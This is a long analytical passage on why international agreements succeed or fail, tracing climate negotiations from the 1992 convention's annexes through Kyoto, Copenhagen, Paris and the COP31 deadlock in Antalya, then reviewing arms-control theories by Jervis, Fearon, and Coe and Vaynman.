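The negotiators turned CBDR into obligations by sorting countries into groups. All parties had to count their emissions, report them and draw up programmes to limit them. Countries in Annex I, a list at the end of the convention, also had to adopt policies aimed at returning their emissions to 1990 levels. The United States had resisted a firm target, and the drafters put the target date, the end of the decade, in a separate, vaguer clause. Countries in Annex II had to pay developing countries' agreed extra costs. Article 4.7 made developing countries' efforts depend on that money and called growth and ending poverty their "first and overriding priorities".

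According to Vanuatu's National Advisory Board, Annex I contained the 1992 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), most of which were rich, along with the European Economic Community and 11 former communist countries. Annex II left out the former communist countries, which had large past emissions but little money, so the negotiators did partly separate responsibility from capability. All other countries, from rich Kuwait to poor Chad, were in a single group.

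Article 3.1 of the climate convention bases countries' duties on their responsibilities and capabilities. Either ground would have shifted part of the cost of cutting emissions from the United States to China as China grew, but the convention's annexes did not.

| Basis for the split | 1990 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Past emissions | US $85, China $15 | US $61, China $39 |
| Size of economy | US $94, China $6 | US $61, China $39 |
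| The annexes | US $100, China $0 | US $100, China $0 |

China could reply that a fair split should also account for its much larger population, which would lower its share. But no measure of responsibility or capability would have kept that share at zero.

The parties could amend the lists, but only with the approval of the country they wanted to move. A country could also volunteer for Annex I duties. The United Nations (1992) edition of the annexes, which notes later changes, lists few additions to Annex I. Croatia, Liechtenstein, Monaco and Slovenia joined in 1998, and the Czech Republic and Slovakia replaced Czechoslovakia that year. Malta joined in 2010 and Cyprus in 2013. China, India, Brazil and the Gulf oil states stayed out, as did Mexico and South Korea, although those two joined the OECD in the 1990s.

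### Berlin exempts developing countries

By their first conference, in Berlin in spring 1995, most parties agreed that the 1992 commitments were too weak. An alliance of small island states proposed that industrial countries cut carbon dioxide emissions to 20 per cent below 1990 levels by 2005. Although these states feared rising seas the most, they asked developing countries for no new commitments.

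Other developing countries were wary of any new agreement. China's delegates called for industrial countries to carry out their existing promises first, according to the *Summary of the First Conference of the Parties* (1995). They also said that China could not accept new categories of countries, which could have separated fast-growing economies from the poorest ones. Saudi Arabia and Iran, both oil exporters, wanted to wait for the next international scientific assessment, and Kuwait called a new agreement premature until industrial countries met their current commitments. Australia objected to limiting action to one group of countries, and New Zealand wanted the developing countries with the largest emissions to help lead the reductions.

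India broke the deadlock among the developing countries by uniting 72 of them, without the oil exporters, behind a paper that supported negotiations on stronger commitments for Annex I countries only. On the last night, the conference president, Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, went back and forth between a room of rich countries and a room of developing ones until they agreed at six in the morning.

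The result was the Berlin Mandate, reprinted for the US Congress in *Global Climate Change* (Morrissey, 1996). Governments would negotiate numerical limits for Annex I countries by 1997 and would "not introduce any new commitments" for the rest. The exemption covered only that round of talks. It also helped persuade India's group to support any new agreement, so industrial countries got something in return. The Clinton administration accepted the mandate, and in July 1996 it called for the new limits to be legally binding.

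### The Senate sets the opposite condition

Ratifying a treaty takes the votes of two thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 can always block one. Morrissey reported that many members of Congress thought the Berlin Mandate was flawed because it kept different duties for different countries. Critics also pointed out that the ministers' declaration from the next conference, in Geneva in July 1996, did not provide for moving a developing country into Annex I as its economy grew.

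Hagel and Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, put the complaint about unequal duties into a Senate resolution, *S. Res. 98* (1997). Senators resolved that the United States should not sign any climate agreement with new limits for Annex I countries unless developing countries also accepted "new specific scheduled commitments" within the same compliance period. They also opposed signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution passed by 95 votes to none on 25 July 1997.

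The Byrd–Hagel resolution did not require equal cuts. Its wording, "limit or reduce", meant that a Chinese promise to slow emissions growth could have satisfied it if the promise was binding and had a date. But the resolution's timing requirement ruled out the State Department's plan to settle limits for industrial countries at the Kyoto conference that December and take up those for developing countries later.

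No agreement with American limits could satisfy both the Berlin Mandate and the Senate.

| New limits in the same period | Berlin Mandate | Senate's condition on developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| For the United States only | Met | Broken |
| For the United States and developing countries | Broken | Met |
| For developing countries only | Broken | Met |
| For neither | Broken | Met |

As in 1946, the two sides disagreed about who should accept limits first, but the senators feared losing factories to free riders, whereas Baruch and Gromyko had each feared being left defenceless. In the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), Hagel cited a draft report for the Department of Energy on six industries, including steel, aluminium and cement. The report found that limits in participating countries would mainly move output,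 jobs and emissions to countries outside the agreement, without reducing emissions significantly.

Senators had different reasons for voting yes. Hagel said that scientists had not established whether there was a problem. Byrd also worried about American industry, but in the *Statement of Senator Robert C. Byrd* he called climate change "a looming threat" and complained that the planned treaty would not deal with it. Some senators would have seen a treaty that included China as an improvement, while others thought no treaty was worth having. In Kenneth Oye's terms, the doubters were in deadlock with any government that wanted limits, whatever China did.

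### Kyoto and the American withdrawal

At Kyoto the delegates kept to the Berlin Mandate and agreed on targets for 38 countries and the European Community, covering carbon dioxide and five other kinds of greenhouse gas. *Text of the Kyoto Protocol*, a page by the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC), gives the average cut as 5 per cent below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. For example, a country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and had a target of 93 per cent of that level could emit 465 million tonnes over the five years, and could buy more allowances from countries that had some to spare.

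*Annex B parties to the Kyoto Protocol* lists different targets for industrial countries. The European Community had to cut its emissions to 92 per cent of their 1990 level, the United States to 93 and Japan to 94. Russia could stay at 100, Australia could rise to 108 and Iceland to 110. The Community then divided its target among its members, so that Germany had to cut by 21 per cent while Portugal, which was poorer, could emit 27 per cent more. Developing countries had no targets. A draft article would have let them volunteer for one, but delegates dropped it in the final session after China, India and others objected.

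The Clinton administration had gone to Kyoto offering only a return to 1990 levels. It accepted a 7 per cent cut and signed the protocol in 1998, but never sent it to the Senate.

George W. Bush became president in January 2001. On 13 March, in his *Letter to Members of the Senate on the Kyoto Protocol* (2001), he opposed the agreement because it exempted "80 percent of the world", including China and India, and would seriously harm the American economy. He also cited the 95–0 vote. At the end of the month he said publicly that he would not accept a plan that would "harm our economy and hurt American workers", as reported in edie's *Bush pulls out of Kyoto Protocol*.

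The 80 per cent was roughly the exempt countries' share of the world's population. They emitted about two fifths of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. In India, the Centre for Science and Environment's *Look who's talking!* replied that the "population centres" Bush had named contributed an insignificant amount. That was a fair complaint for the average Indian, who emitted about a twentieth as much as the average American, but it was not true of China as a whole, which was already the second-largest emitter.

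The protocol narrowly survived without the United States. To take effect, it needed ratification by industrial countries that had produced at least 55 per cent of the group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990, and the United States alone accounted for 36 per cent. Without the United States, the protocol could not reach that threshold unless Russia ratified it. Russia did so in late 2004, and the protocol took effect in February 2005.

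### How much CBDR explains

The exemption for developing countries was the objection to Kyoto that senators and Bush repeated most, and some American opponents of the protocol treat it as a complete explanation for the refusal. Kyoto "was never ratified because it violated Byrd-Hagel", according to the Heritage Foundation's *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen*, an advocacy piece by a conservative think tank. But the Senate had approved the 1992 convention, which contains CBDR, and the United States had joined an ozone treaty that was more lenient toward developing countries. The European Union and Japan ratified Kyoto with the same exemption. Rich countries, including the United States, could evidently accept the principle by itself.

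The fixed annexes made Kyoto harder for the United States to accept. If the negotiators had set a threshold, such as requiring limits once a country's emissions per person reached the world average, China would have crossed it around 2005, in time for Kyoto's first commitment period. Byrd could have pointed to a scheduled Chinese commitment, and India would still be exempt today. China might well have refused such a rule, since it had rejected new categories in Berlin. Still, the American complaint about China was largely about a list that could not change without China's consent.

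A threshold would not have addressed the Senate's other condition, which concerned cost. American emissions of carbon dioxide grew by about a sixth during the 1990s, so by 2000 the Kyoto target meant a cut of roughly a fifth in about ten years. Europe had an easier start because British and German emissions had fallen since 1990, for reasons that had little to do with climate policy. Britain was already replacing coal with gas, and East German industry had collapsed after reunification. The cost of cutting emissions also explains much of the resistance from China and India, which relied on coal for the growth they wanted.

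High costs strengthened opposition within the United States. Big companies in the Global Climate Coalition lobbied the American government against any targets, according to the encyclopedia entry *Berlin Mandate*, and the main trade union federation, farmers and manufacturers all testified against the planned treaty at Hagel's hearings. The Senate had already dropped Clinton's proposed energy tax in 1993, before the Berlin Mandate was adopted.

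Bush's letter of March 2001 is the best evidence that cost and domestic politics mattered more than the exemption. In it he refused to limit carbon dioxide from American power stations, abandoning a campaign promise, as The Christian Science Monitor's *US climate policy alarms Europe* reported. His reasons were that coal supplied more than half of the country's electricity, that energy prices were rising and that the science was incomplete, none of which concerned China or India. A binding Chinese target would have taken away the opponents' most popular argument and might have won over senators who thought like Byrd, but it seems unlikely to have secured all 67 votes.

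## 2007–2026: Climate negotiations from Copenhagen to Antalya

Kyoto's targets ran out in 2012 and bound neither the United States nor China, which together produced about two fifths of the world's carbon dioxide. At a conference in Bali in December 2007, governments gave themselves two years to negotiate a wider agreement. Developing countries offered to limit their emissions with money and technology from richer countries, in a "measurable, reportable and verifiable manner". The negotiators did not decide who would check the cuts that a developing country paid for itself.

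### Copenhagen

Before the Copenhagen conference opened on 7 December 2009, the largest emitters announced what they would do by 2020.

| Party | Pledge for 2020 |
|---|---|
| United States | About 17 per cent below 2005 emissions |
| European Union | 20 per cent below 1990 emissions, or 30 per cent if others made comparable efforts |
| China | 40 to 45 per cent less carbon dioxide per unit of economic output than in 2005 |
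| India | 20 to 25 per cent less per unit of output than in 2005 |
| Brazil | 36 to 39 per cent below projected emissions |
| South Africa | 34 per cent below projected emissions |

The American pledge amounted to a cut in emissions of only 3 or 4 per cent from 1990 levels. If China's economy grew by 8 per cent a year for 15 years, it would become 3.2 times as large, and China's pledge would allow emissions to rise by roughly 75 to 90 per cent. Other governments would have to trust China's figures for both emissions and output to judge whether it had kept its pledge.

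On the second day of the Copenhagen conference, The Guardian published a draft agreement that the Danish hosts had shown to a few governments. It proposed halving world emissions from 1990 levels by 2050, with rich countries cutting theirs by 80 per cent. In 1990 the world had emitted about 23 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 14 billion of it from rich countries. The targets would therefore have limited the world to about 11.5 billion tonnes in 2050 and rich countries to about 2.8 billion, leaving about 8.7 billion for developing countries. Developing countries were already emitting about twice that, and their delegates objected to both the limit and the secrecy.

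The Americans pressed China on verification. On 17 December Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said that the United States would help raise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020 if all the major economies opened their actions to scrutiny. Chinese officials were willing to publish their own figures but considered it an infringement of sovereignty for outsiders to check cuts that China paid for itself. Soviet leaders had refused inspectors partly because inspectors might find military targets. China had fewer such secrets to protect in its power stations, but outside review could have turned a voluntary goal into something closer to an obligation.

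On the last day about two dozen leaders tried to write the agreement themselves. The Chinese premier, Wen Jiabao, sent a deputy foreign minister, who refused to accept any 2050 targets for cutting emissions, even the rich countries' own target of 80 per cent. In a recording that the magazine Der Spiegel later published, Angela Merkel, by then Germany's chancellor, told him that developing countries would have to cut emissions even if rich ones emitted nothing. He replied that industrial countries had caused the problem.

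That evening President Obama went to see Wen and found him with the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa. The five agreed that developing countries would report their own actions every two years, subject to "international consultations and analysis" that respected national sovereignty. Only projects that other countries paid for would face full international verification. This gave Obama some outside scrutiny while letting Wen avoid anything resembling inspection. The agreement left out the figures for 2050, and the European leaders, who were not in the room, had little choice but to accept it.

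The Copenhagen Accord set a goal of keeping warming below 2°C and invited countries to submit their own pledges by the end of January 2010. Rich countries promised close to $30 billion for 2010 to 2012 and set a goal of raising $100 billion a year by 2020 from public and private sources. But parties to the climate convention decide by consensus because they have never agreed on a voting rule. Venezuela, Bolivia, Sudan, Tuvalu and a few others objected in the final session, so the conference only "took note" of the accord. Hindustan Times' *COP31 ends without a deal* calls this the closest precedent for the failure in Antalya 17 years later. In Cancún in 2010, the parties adopted most of the accord's contents after the Mexican chair overruled Bolivia, the only country still objecting.

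### Countries set their own targets

At the next conference, in Durban in December 2011, the European Union offered to accept a second round of Kyoto targets if the other large emitters would negotiate a new agreement. Small island states and many of the poorest countries backed the offer. India held out longest, and its minister and the European commissioner settled the wording in a huddle on the conference floor. Governments agreed to negotiate by 2015 "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force" that applied to all parties. Unlike the Berlin Mandate, the Durban decision did not exempt developing countries from new commitments. But it did not specify which parts of the new agreement would be binding.

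In Paris on 12 December 2015, governments adopted an agreement with binding procedures and voluntary targets. Every country must submit a target it chooses itself, called a nationally determined contribution, and a new one every five years that should go further than the last. Every country must also report its emissions and progress under common rules, with more leeway for those that lack the capacity. Outside experts review the reports in a "non-intrusive, non-punitive manner". The agreement does not require a country to meet its target, and the committee that oversees compliance cannot punish a country for missing it. Every five years the parties also review their collective progress in a global stocktake, which does not assess individual countries.

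On the last afternoon of the 2015 Paris conference, American lawyers found that the final draft said industrial countries "shall" cut emissions across their whole economies. Obama could join without the Senate's approval only if the target was not legally binding, so the Americans insisted on "should". A member of the UN secretariat read out the change in a list of technical corrections, and no country objected.

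The Paris Agreement kept the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities and added "in the light of different national circumstances", a phrase from a 2014 joint announcement by the United States and China. It dropped the fixed lists that had divided countries since 1992. Rich countries still had to provide finance, but China and the United States now had the same basic duties to set a target and report on it.

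This ended the dispute over who should accept limits first, because no country had to accept a binding one. A government that sets its own target early can abandon it later if its rivals do nothing, so it risks much less by moving first. But it has the same incentive to free ride as before. In the earlier game with ten states, each contribution of 1 returns only 0.3 to the state that makes it, whether that state or a treaty sets the amount. Supporters of the Paris design hoped that publicity, regular revision and cheaper clean energy would push the targets up.

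Critics of voluntary targets say governments will mostly promise what they already intended to do. Supporters can point to Canada, which was going to miss its binding Kyoto target by a wide margin. The day after the Durban conference ended, Canada announced that it would leave the protocol, and it never paid a penalty. Binding targets would probably also have kept China and the United States out. The realistic alternative to Paris was therefore a stricter agreement among fewer countries, many of which could have left when the cost rose.

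### What Paris has delivered

The UN Environment Programme compares countries' plans with the Paris goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. Its emissions gap report of November 2025 projected 2.3 to 2.5°C of warming this century if every country carried out its plan in full, and 2.8°C under existing policies. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, projections were 3 to 3.5°C. This is a large improvement, but the agreement did not cause all of it. Solar panels became about 90 per cent cheaper in the 2010s, largely because of German subsidies and Chinese factories that predated the agreement.

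Greenhouse gas emissions have not started to fall, and in 2024 they reached a record equivalent to 57.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The plans in the 2025 report would cut emissions by about 15 per cent between 2019 and 2035, but a path to 2°C requires a 35 per cent cut and a path to 1.5°C requires 55 per cent. The draft that governments rejected in Antalya in November 2026 gave a slightly worse projection of about 2.6°C of warming if current plans are fully carried out, according to the Hindustan Times' *COP31 failure represents a serious setback for global climate action*.

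Rich countries first met their goal of $100 billion a year in climate finance in 2022, two years late, and much of the money was loans. At Baku in 2024 they agreed to take the lead in raising at least $300 billion a year by 2035, far less than developing countries had asked for.

### The United States leaves twice

President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. He complained that it let China keep increasing its emissions, although the agreement also let the United States choose its own target. The agreement's rules delayed the exit until 4 November 2020. President Biden rejoined in February 2021, and Trump gave notice again on returning to office in January 2025. The second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026.

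These withdrawals add to the evidence that the exemption for developing countries was only part of the American objection to Kyoto. The Paris Agreement had no such exemption and no binding target, yet a Republican president still withdrew from it twice, mainly citing cost and national sovereignty. No other government left during Trump's first term. Each could keep its own target whatever the United States did, and each had other reasons to want much of what it had promised, such as cleaner air and less imported fuel.

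On 7 January 2026 Trump also ordered the government to withdraw from the 1992 convention. A withdrawal takes effect a year after the United Nations receives formal notice, so the United States was still legally a party during the Antalya conference that November, though it sent no delegation. Lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rejoin the convention under the Senate's 1992 vote or would need a new two-thirds vote. The United States would have to be a party to the convention before it could rejoin the Paris Agreement.

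### The deadlock in Antalya

Antalya hosted COP31, the 31st Conference of the Parties to the UN climate convention, from 9 to 22 November 2026. Turkey held the presidency, and Australia's climate minister, Chris Bowen, led the negotiations. War in Iran had raised oil prices, and many governments were more worried about energy supplies than about emissions. Turkey and Australia wanted the conference to adopt an "Antalya pact", a political statement that diplomats call a cover decision. Such statements have been common since the 2021 Glasgow conference, but the negotiations do not require them, as allAfrica's *How Did the COP31 Climate Agreement Fall Apart* explains.

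The parties disagreed most openly about whether to name fossil fuels. In Dubai in 2023 they agreed for the first time to "transition away from fossil fuels" in energy systems, but they left the words out of the main agreements in 2024 and 2025. McDonnell (2025), in *COP30 falls short of ambitious deal*, reported that observers of the 2025 talks in Belém blamed Gulf states, Russia and India for preventing the final decision from including a plan to carry out the Dubai promise. Brazil, the host that year, then drew up a voluntary plan.

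In Antalya, the first draft mentioned fossil fuels, but the presidency removed the reference on 19 November. Daily Maverick's *Longest-ever UN climate talks collapse over fossil fuels and funding* (2026) attributes the change to pressure from Saudi Arabia, India and China. The final draft recalled the Dubai agreement "in its entirety" without restating what that agreement covered. According to Das's *COP31 ends with no major deal* (2026), the final draft also set goals of supplying 35 per cent of the world's final energy use with electricity by 2035 and of capturing and storing billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide. Critics of carbon capture feared that producers would use it to justify continuing to sell oil and gas.

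The other dispute was over money for adaptation, such as flood defences and drought-resistant crops. In Belém, governments had called for at least tripling this money by 2035 but had not specified the baseline. Rich countries had earlier promised about $40 billion a year by 2025, which would triple to $120 billion. They provided about $26 billion in 2023, which would triple to $78 billion. African governments wanted the $120 billion in writing. The figure was in the first draft but not the second, and in the final version governments only asked a committee for options on the baseline.

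The conference overran by two days, the longest delay in its history. On 22 November Ireland's climate minister, Darragh O'Brien, told the closing session that the European Union would not endorse a text that did not mention fossil fuels. At least 32 countries rejected the text, according to Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026), and the Turkish president of the conference declared that there was no consensus.

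Delegates deadlocked over a final pact but adopted decisions on 36 other items, including rules for carbon markets and further talks on finance, according to the presidency's count in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Carbon Brief says many newspapers were wrong to report that the conference had ended with no agreement at all. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) describes the results on helping workers in declining industries and countries struck by disasters as fairly limited or procedural.

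### Competing explanations for the failure

European officials blamed the oil and gas producers. Wopke Hoekstra, the EU's climate commissioner, complained in The Business Times' *COP31* that a minority of any size could derail the process. The consensus rule allows this, but it also let the European Union and its partners block a text that most countries seemed ready to accept. Under the ozone treaty, a two-thirds majority with enough support from both rich and poor countries could have decided the matter either way.

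Producer states defended their right to choose their own path. Mohammad Ayoub, a Saudi negotiator, argued in Business Standard's *Energy security trumps climate action at COP31* that the world had already used four fifths of the emissions compatible with 1.5°C, which left a fifth for countries that had not had their share. According to Outlook India's *EU Rejects Antalya Pact As COP31 Becomes Longest-Ever UN Climate Summit*, Russia's delegate warned that cutting the supply of fossil fuels faster than demand would cause shortages and price shocks. The Saudi argument about fairness is hard to separate from the kingdom's interest in selling oil, and a poor country with little past pollution can make it more convincingly.

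Many developing countries held the European Union responsible for the pact's collapse. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) write in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* that these countries disliked the text but were willing to adopt it, and that the EU had threatened to walk out. Their publisher, the Third World Network, campaigns on behalf of developing countries, and their account of the private meetings relies on unnamed sources. India did confirm publicly that it and its negotiating partners had reservations but were prepared to go ahead.

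Campaigners added that the EU had used fossil fuels as an excuse to avoid paying. A spokesperson for the European Commission denied this in Report's *EU didn't endorse outcomes of COP31, faces criticism regarding climate finance* (2026). The EU and its members gave €32.3 billion in public climate finance in 2025, more than anyone else, but several negotiators complained that the EU had ruled out new commitments before the talks began. Turkish officials gave reporters another account, in which Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions and the EU had then raised objections over trade.

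The European explanation fits the public record best. EU governments had demanded explicit wording on fossil fuels in October, and O'Brien gave its absence as his reason for refusing. Nobody has confirmed the Turkish story about trade. But the shortage of money probably weakened the EU's position, because it was asking poorer countries to endorse a move away from fossil fuels while offering little new help with the cost. Rich countries had won over China and India on ozone by paying for the change. More money might have persuaded India or the African governments in Antalya, but it was unlikely to persuade Saudi Arabia, which would lose its main export.

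Countries did not divide simply into rich and poor.

| Party | Wording on fossil fuels | Finance | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Demanded it | Ruled out new commitments | Rejected it |
| Marshall Islands, Vanuatu, Belize | Demanded it | Small island states wanted rich countries to pay more | Rejected it |
| Saudi Arabia | Opposed it, but reportedly accepted an indirect reference | Did not make it the main issue | Reportedly willing to accept it |
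| India | Opposed it | Wanted rich countries to pay more | Ready to accept it with reservations |
| African Group | Reportedly opposed adding the voluntary plan | Wanted $120 billion a year for adaptation | Criticised it |

Saudi Arabia is richer per person than several members of the European Union, yet it negotiates as a developing country. Panama, also a developing country, sided with the Europeans. The most vulnerable countries disagreed among themselves too. According to Chatterjee and Kung, some small islands and some of the poorest states opposed putting the voluntary plan in the decision. India and Nigeria supported Brazil's plan outside the talks, according to allAfrica. This allowed them to support it without accepting language in a formal decision that other governments might later use to press them for more.

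The same concern blocked a decision on the future of the Mitigation Work Programme, which helps countries cut emissions. The EU, small island states and some Latin American countries wanted to tie it more closely to the global stocktake. In *Failure to agree on continuation of Mitigation Work Programme*, Chatterjee (2026) reported that Russia and the Arab countries objected, saying this would put pressure on targets that each country was entitled to set for itself. Every country had joined the Paris Agreement because it could set its own target, and some now used that freedom as grounds to resist making the agreement stricter.

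Governments that want to go faster have started working outside the UN talks. By the end of COP31, about 30 states had published or announced their own plans to give up coal, oil and gas, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Licht und Schatten am Rande der COP31* (2026). But during the conference, Trump, Putin and Xi announced at their three-way summit that they would increase production and deliveries of oil products, and the EU postponed its methane rules for fuel importers by two years because energy was expensive.

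## 1978–2023: Theories of when armed rivals can agree

A country that disarms while its rival secretly arms may lose a war, a greater risk than the money it would lose by keeping a climate promise that others break. Since the 1970s, political scientists have tried to explain why enemies nevertheless agree on some limits but not most others. They disagree about the main obstacle. Some blame fear of attack or haggling over terms, and others blame the danger of letting in a rival's inspectors.

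### Telling defence from offence

Robert Jervis's 1978 article is about the "security dilemma", in which a state's efforts to protect itself make its neighbours less safe. A country that fears invasion may buy tanks. Its neighbour sees tanks that could cross the border and buys its own, and both end up poorer and no safer. Jervis argued that the severity of this problem depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

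| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons look alike | Most dangerous: peaceful states arm as aggressors do | Rivals alarm one another, but all can be fairly safe |
| Weapons look different | Aggression may pay, but others get a warning | Safest: peaceful states can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

If offensive and defensive weapons look different, a government that only wants to be left alone can build forts instead of tanks, and its neighbours can see the choice. A treaty can then ban offensive weapons with very little harm to peaceful states. If defence is also easier than attack, a state that trusts the wrong rival has time to recover. As in the stag hunt, a state needs less trust in its rival when it would lose less by restraining itself alone.

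Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meanings of "offensive" and "defensive". Jervis counted a submarine missile that can destroy a city but not a protected silo as defensive, because it can punish an enemy but not disarm one. By the same reasoning, the ABM Treaty of 1972 limited an offensive weapon, since a missile shield over a country's own cities could make attack look safe.

Many weapons are hard to classify as offensive or defensive. Armies can use tanks to invade or to repel an invasion. At the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in 1932, delegates argued for months over which arms were offensive, and they tended to classify their own as defensive. Critics of Jervis also point out that reassurance is risky even when the categories are clear, because a state usually proves its peaceful intentions by giving up something it would need if it were wrong about its rival.

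In a second article, *Security Regimes* (1982), Jervis asked when great powers will follow rules of restraint that go beyond their immediate interest. He argued that they must all prefer a regulated order to fending for themselves, and each must believe that the others do too. None can think that expansion is the best route to safety, and all must regard war and arms races as costly. His best example was the cooperation among European powers for some years after Napoleon's defeat in 1815. He doubted that American–Soviet relations met the standard, because narrow self-interest explained most of the restraint on both sides.

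### Holding out for better terms

Jervis explained when a state can safely show restraint, but said less about the terms it will accept. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, pointed out that a treaty nearly always has several possible versions. States have to bargain over which one to adopt before they can enforce it, and the repeated prisoner's dilemma covers only the enforcement.

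In Fearon's model, two states can choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each has a different favourite, so each holds out, hoping the other will give in. The delay hurts both. Once they have a deal, either can cheat for a while before the other notices, and then cooperation ends for good.

Suppose the better deal is worth 1 a year to a state, the worse one is worth 0, and each state loses 5 a year while there is no deal. A state that cheats gains 10 a year until the other side notices. The table shows what happens as governments place more weight on future gains, or discount them less.

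| Discount on future gains, per year | Average wait for a deal, if neither side gives in at once | Longest delay in noticing a breach that still deters cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1 year | 4 years |
| 5 per cent | 2 years | 8 years |
| 2 per cent | 5 years | 20 years |

Fearon showed that a long future can delay the start of cooperation as well as make it more likely, which is the effect earlier theorists had expected. Patient governments are easier to hold to an agreement, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but they also bargain harder. Better terms would benefit them for decades, so each is willing to wait another year for the other to concede.

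States can fight over the order in which they accept limits. If a treaty will last for decades, a government that agrees to go first may set a pattern for every later round, which gives both sides a reason to refuse. Fearon's theory therefore predicts standoffs like the one between supporters of the Berlin Mandate and the US Senate, but only if each side would rather give way than have no treaty. It does not apply to senators who wanted no treaty at all, because they were not holding out for better terms.

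Fearon's main example is the arms race of the 1950s. American officials said that they could not enforce disarmament without inspectors on Soviet soil. Khrushchev did not trust American promises that inspectors would not spy, and told the American diplomat Averell Harriman, "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese." Fearon accepts that the inspection problem prevented some agreements, but thinks the dispute over terms mattered more. In June 1955 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return.

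Another political scientist, Matthew Evangelista, had concluded from the same period that American officials preferred the arms race to any agreement they could get, a situation known as deadlock. Fearon instead sees a standoff, in which Dulles disliked the cost of the race but expected Moscow to give in first. Negotiators can do nothing about a true deadlock, but a standoff may end when waiting becomes more expensive or when one side stops expecting the other to yield. Dulles's memorandum is valuable because it records his reasons, and the two situations look almost identical from outside.

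Fearon acknowledges gaps in the theory. Real negotiators can usually compromise, and bargaining theory gives no clear prediction about delay when many compromises are possible. Nobody can measure a government's patience directly, so he offers a rough comparison instead. Border disputes, whose settlement should last indefinitely, often continue for decades, while central banks agree quickly on joint action to steady a currency. This pattern fits the theory, though territory also matters more to governments than most currency operations do.

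The record of negotiations is also misleading, because governments that think no deal could be enforced have little reason to bargain seriously. Historians who study only serious talks will therefore find plenty of haggling and little fear of cheating. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger 2024) makes the related complaint that specialists now concentrate on how rivals can prove compliance without helping each other's spies, when they should first ask why adversaries would negotiate at all.

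### Inspections that expose too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) puts spying at the centre of its explanation for why rivals seldom agree to limit arms. Arms are expensive, so two rivals could in principle save money by agreeing to the outcome an arms race would produce. Their failure to do so is usually attributed to each side's fear that the other will cheat in secret. A state can remove that fear by letting the other side inspect, so a theory must also explain why states so often refuse.

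They answer that inspectors also see things they did not come to check. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may show how to attack the base. An agreement must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use the information than keep the agreement.

A simple example shows how the conditions can conflict. Suppose a state gains 10 by complying, compared with no deal. If it cheats, it gains 20 if the other side misses it and loses 30 if caught. If the chance of detection is *p*, the average payoff from cheating is 20(1 − *p*) − 30*p* = 20 − 50*p*, so complying is at least as good when *p* is 0.2 or more.

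Now suppose that monitoring exposes secrets, which lowers each state's payoff by *kp* whether or not it cheats. A deal is then worth 10 − *kp* to each state, so both want it only if *p* is at most 10/*k*.

| Cost of exposure, *k* | Detection needed to deter cheating | Most detection the states will accept | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 1 | Yes |
| 50 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Barely |
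| 100 | 0.2 | 0.1 | No |

With *k* at 100, both governments may sincerely want the limits and still have no acceptable way to check them. Satellites can make the deal possible by providing some chance of detection without exposing anything new. If that chance is already 15 per cent, inspectors need to add only 5 percentage points, which reduces each side's gain from the deal by 5 and still leaves it 5 better off.

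In Coe and Vaynman's own model, losing secrets is more dangerous than a fixed loss because it makes the inspecting state stronger in any future conflict, and the inspected state fears that its rival will no longer prefer peace. They show that if inspection exposed nothing useful, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting or decisive the banned weapon was. In an online appendix, they get the same main results when both sides can arm. Temptation still matters when inspection does expose secrets. If the gain from undetected cheating were 200 instead of 20, detection would have to reach about 83 per cent, and a deal would fail if *k* rose much above 12.

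#### The evidence from three arms races

Coe and Vaynman call arms control exceedingly rare but do not count agreements. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 since 1713, somewhat more than the number of wars between states. That is less than one a year, even on a broad definition that includes terms victors imposed on defeated countries, such as the Treaty of Versailles. Military spending gives some idea of what rivalry cost despite these agreements. In 2016 it was about 2.2 per cent of world output, or $2.7 trillion by the estimate Coe and Vaynman use.

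They test their theory on three cases, beginning with the great powers between the world wars. The naval treaties of Washington and London limited battleships, which took years to build in open dockyards, so governments could verify compliance using spies and newspapers. Governments also discussed limits on armies and aircraft but agreed on none. A civil aircraft factory could soon switch to making bombers, and only inspectors could detect the change. Inspection was feasible, as the Allies had shown in defeated Germany. But Britain had promised in 1925 to help defend France, and in 1933 its navy minister worried that inspectors would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard", meaning Britain's military weakness.

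In Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991, the sites that inspectors most needed to see were also essential to Saddam Hussein's personal security. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his bodyguard. The United States was backing attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to contact plotters. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to these sites, which American officials took as proof of guilt. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not put the regime at risk, Iraq would have opened the sites and the 2003 war would not have happened. This conclusion goes further than the evidence allows, because Congress had made Saddam's removal official American policy in 1998, and a clean inspection report might not have changed that policy.

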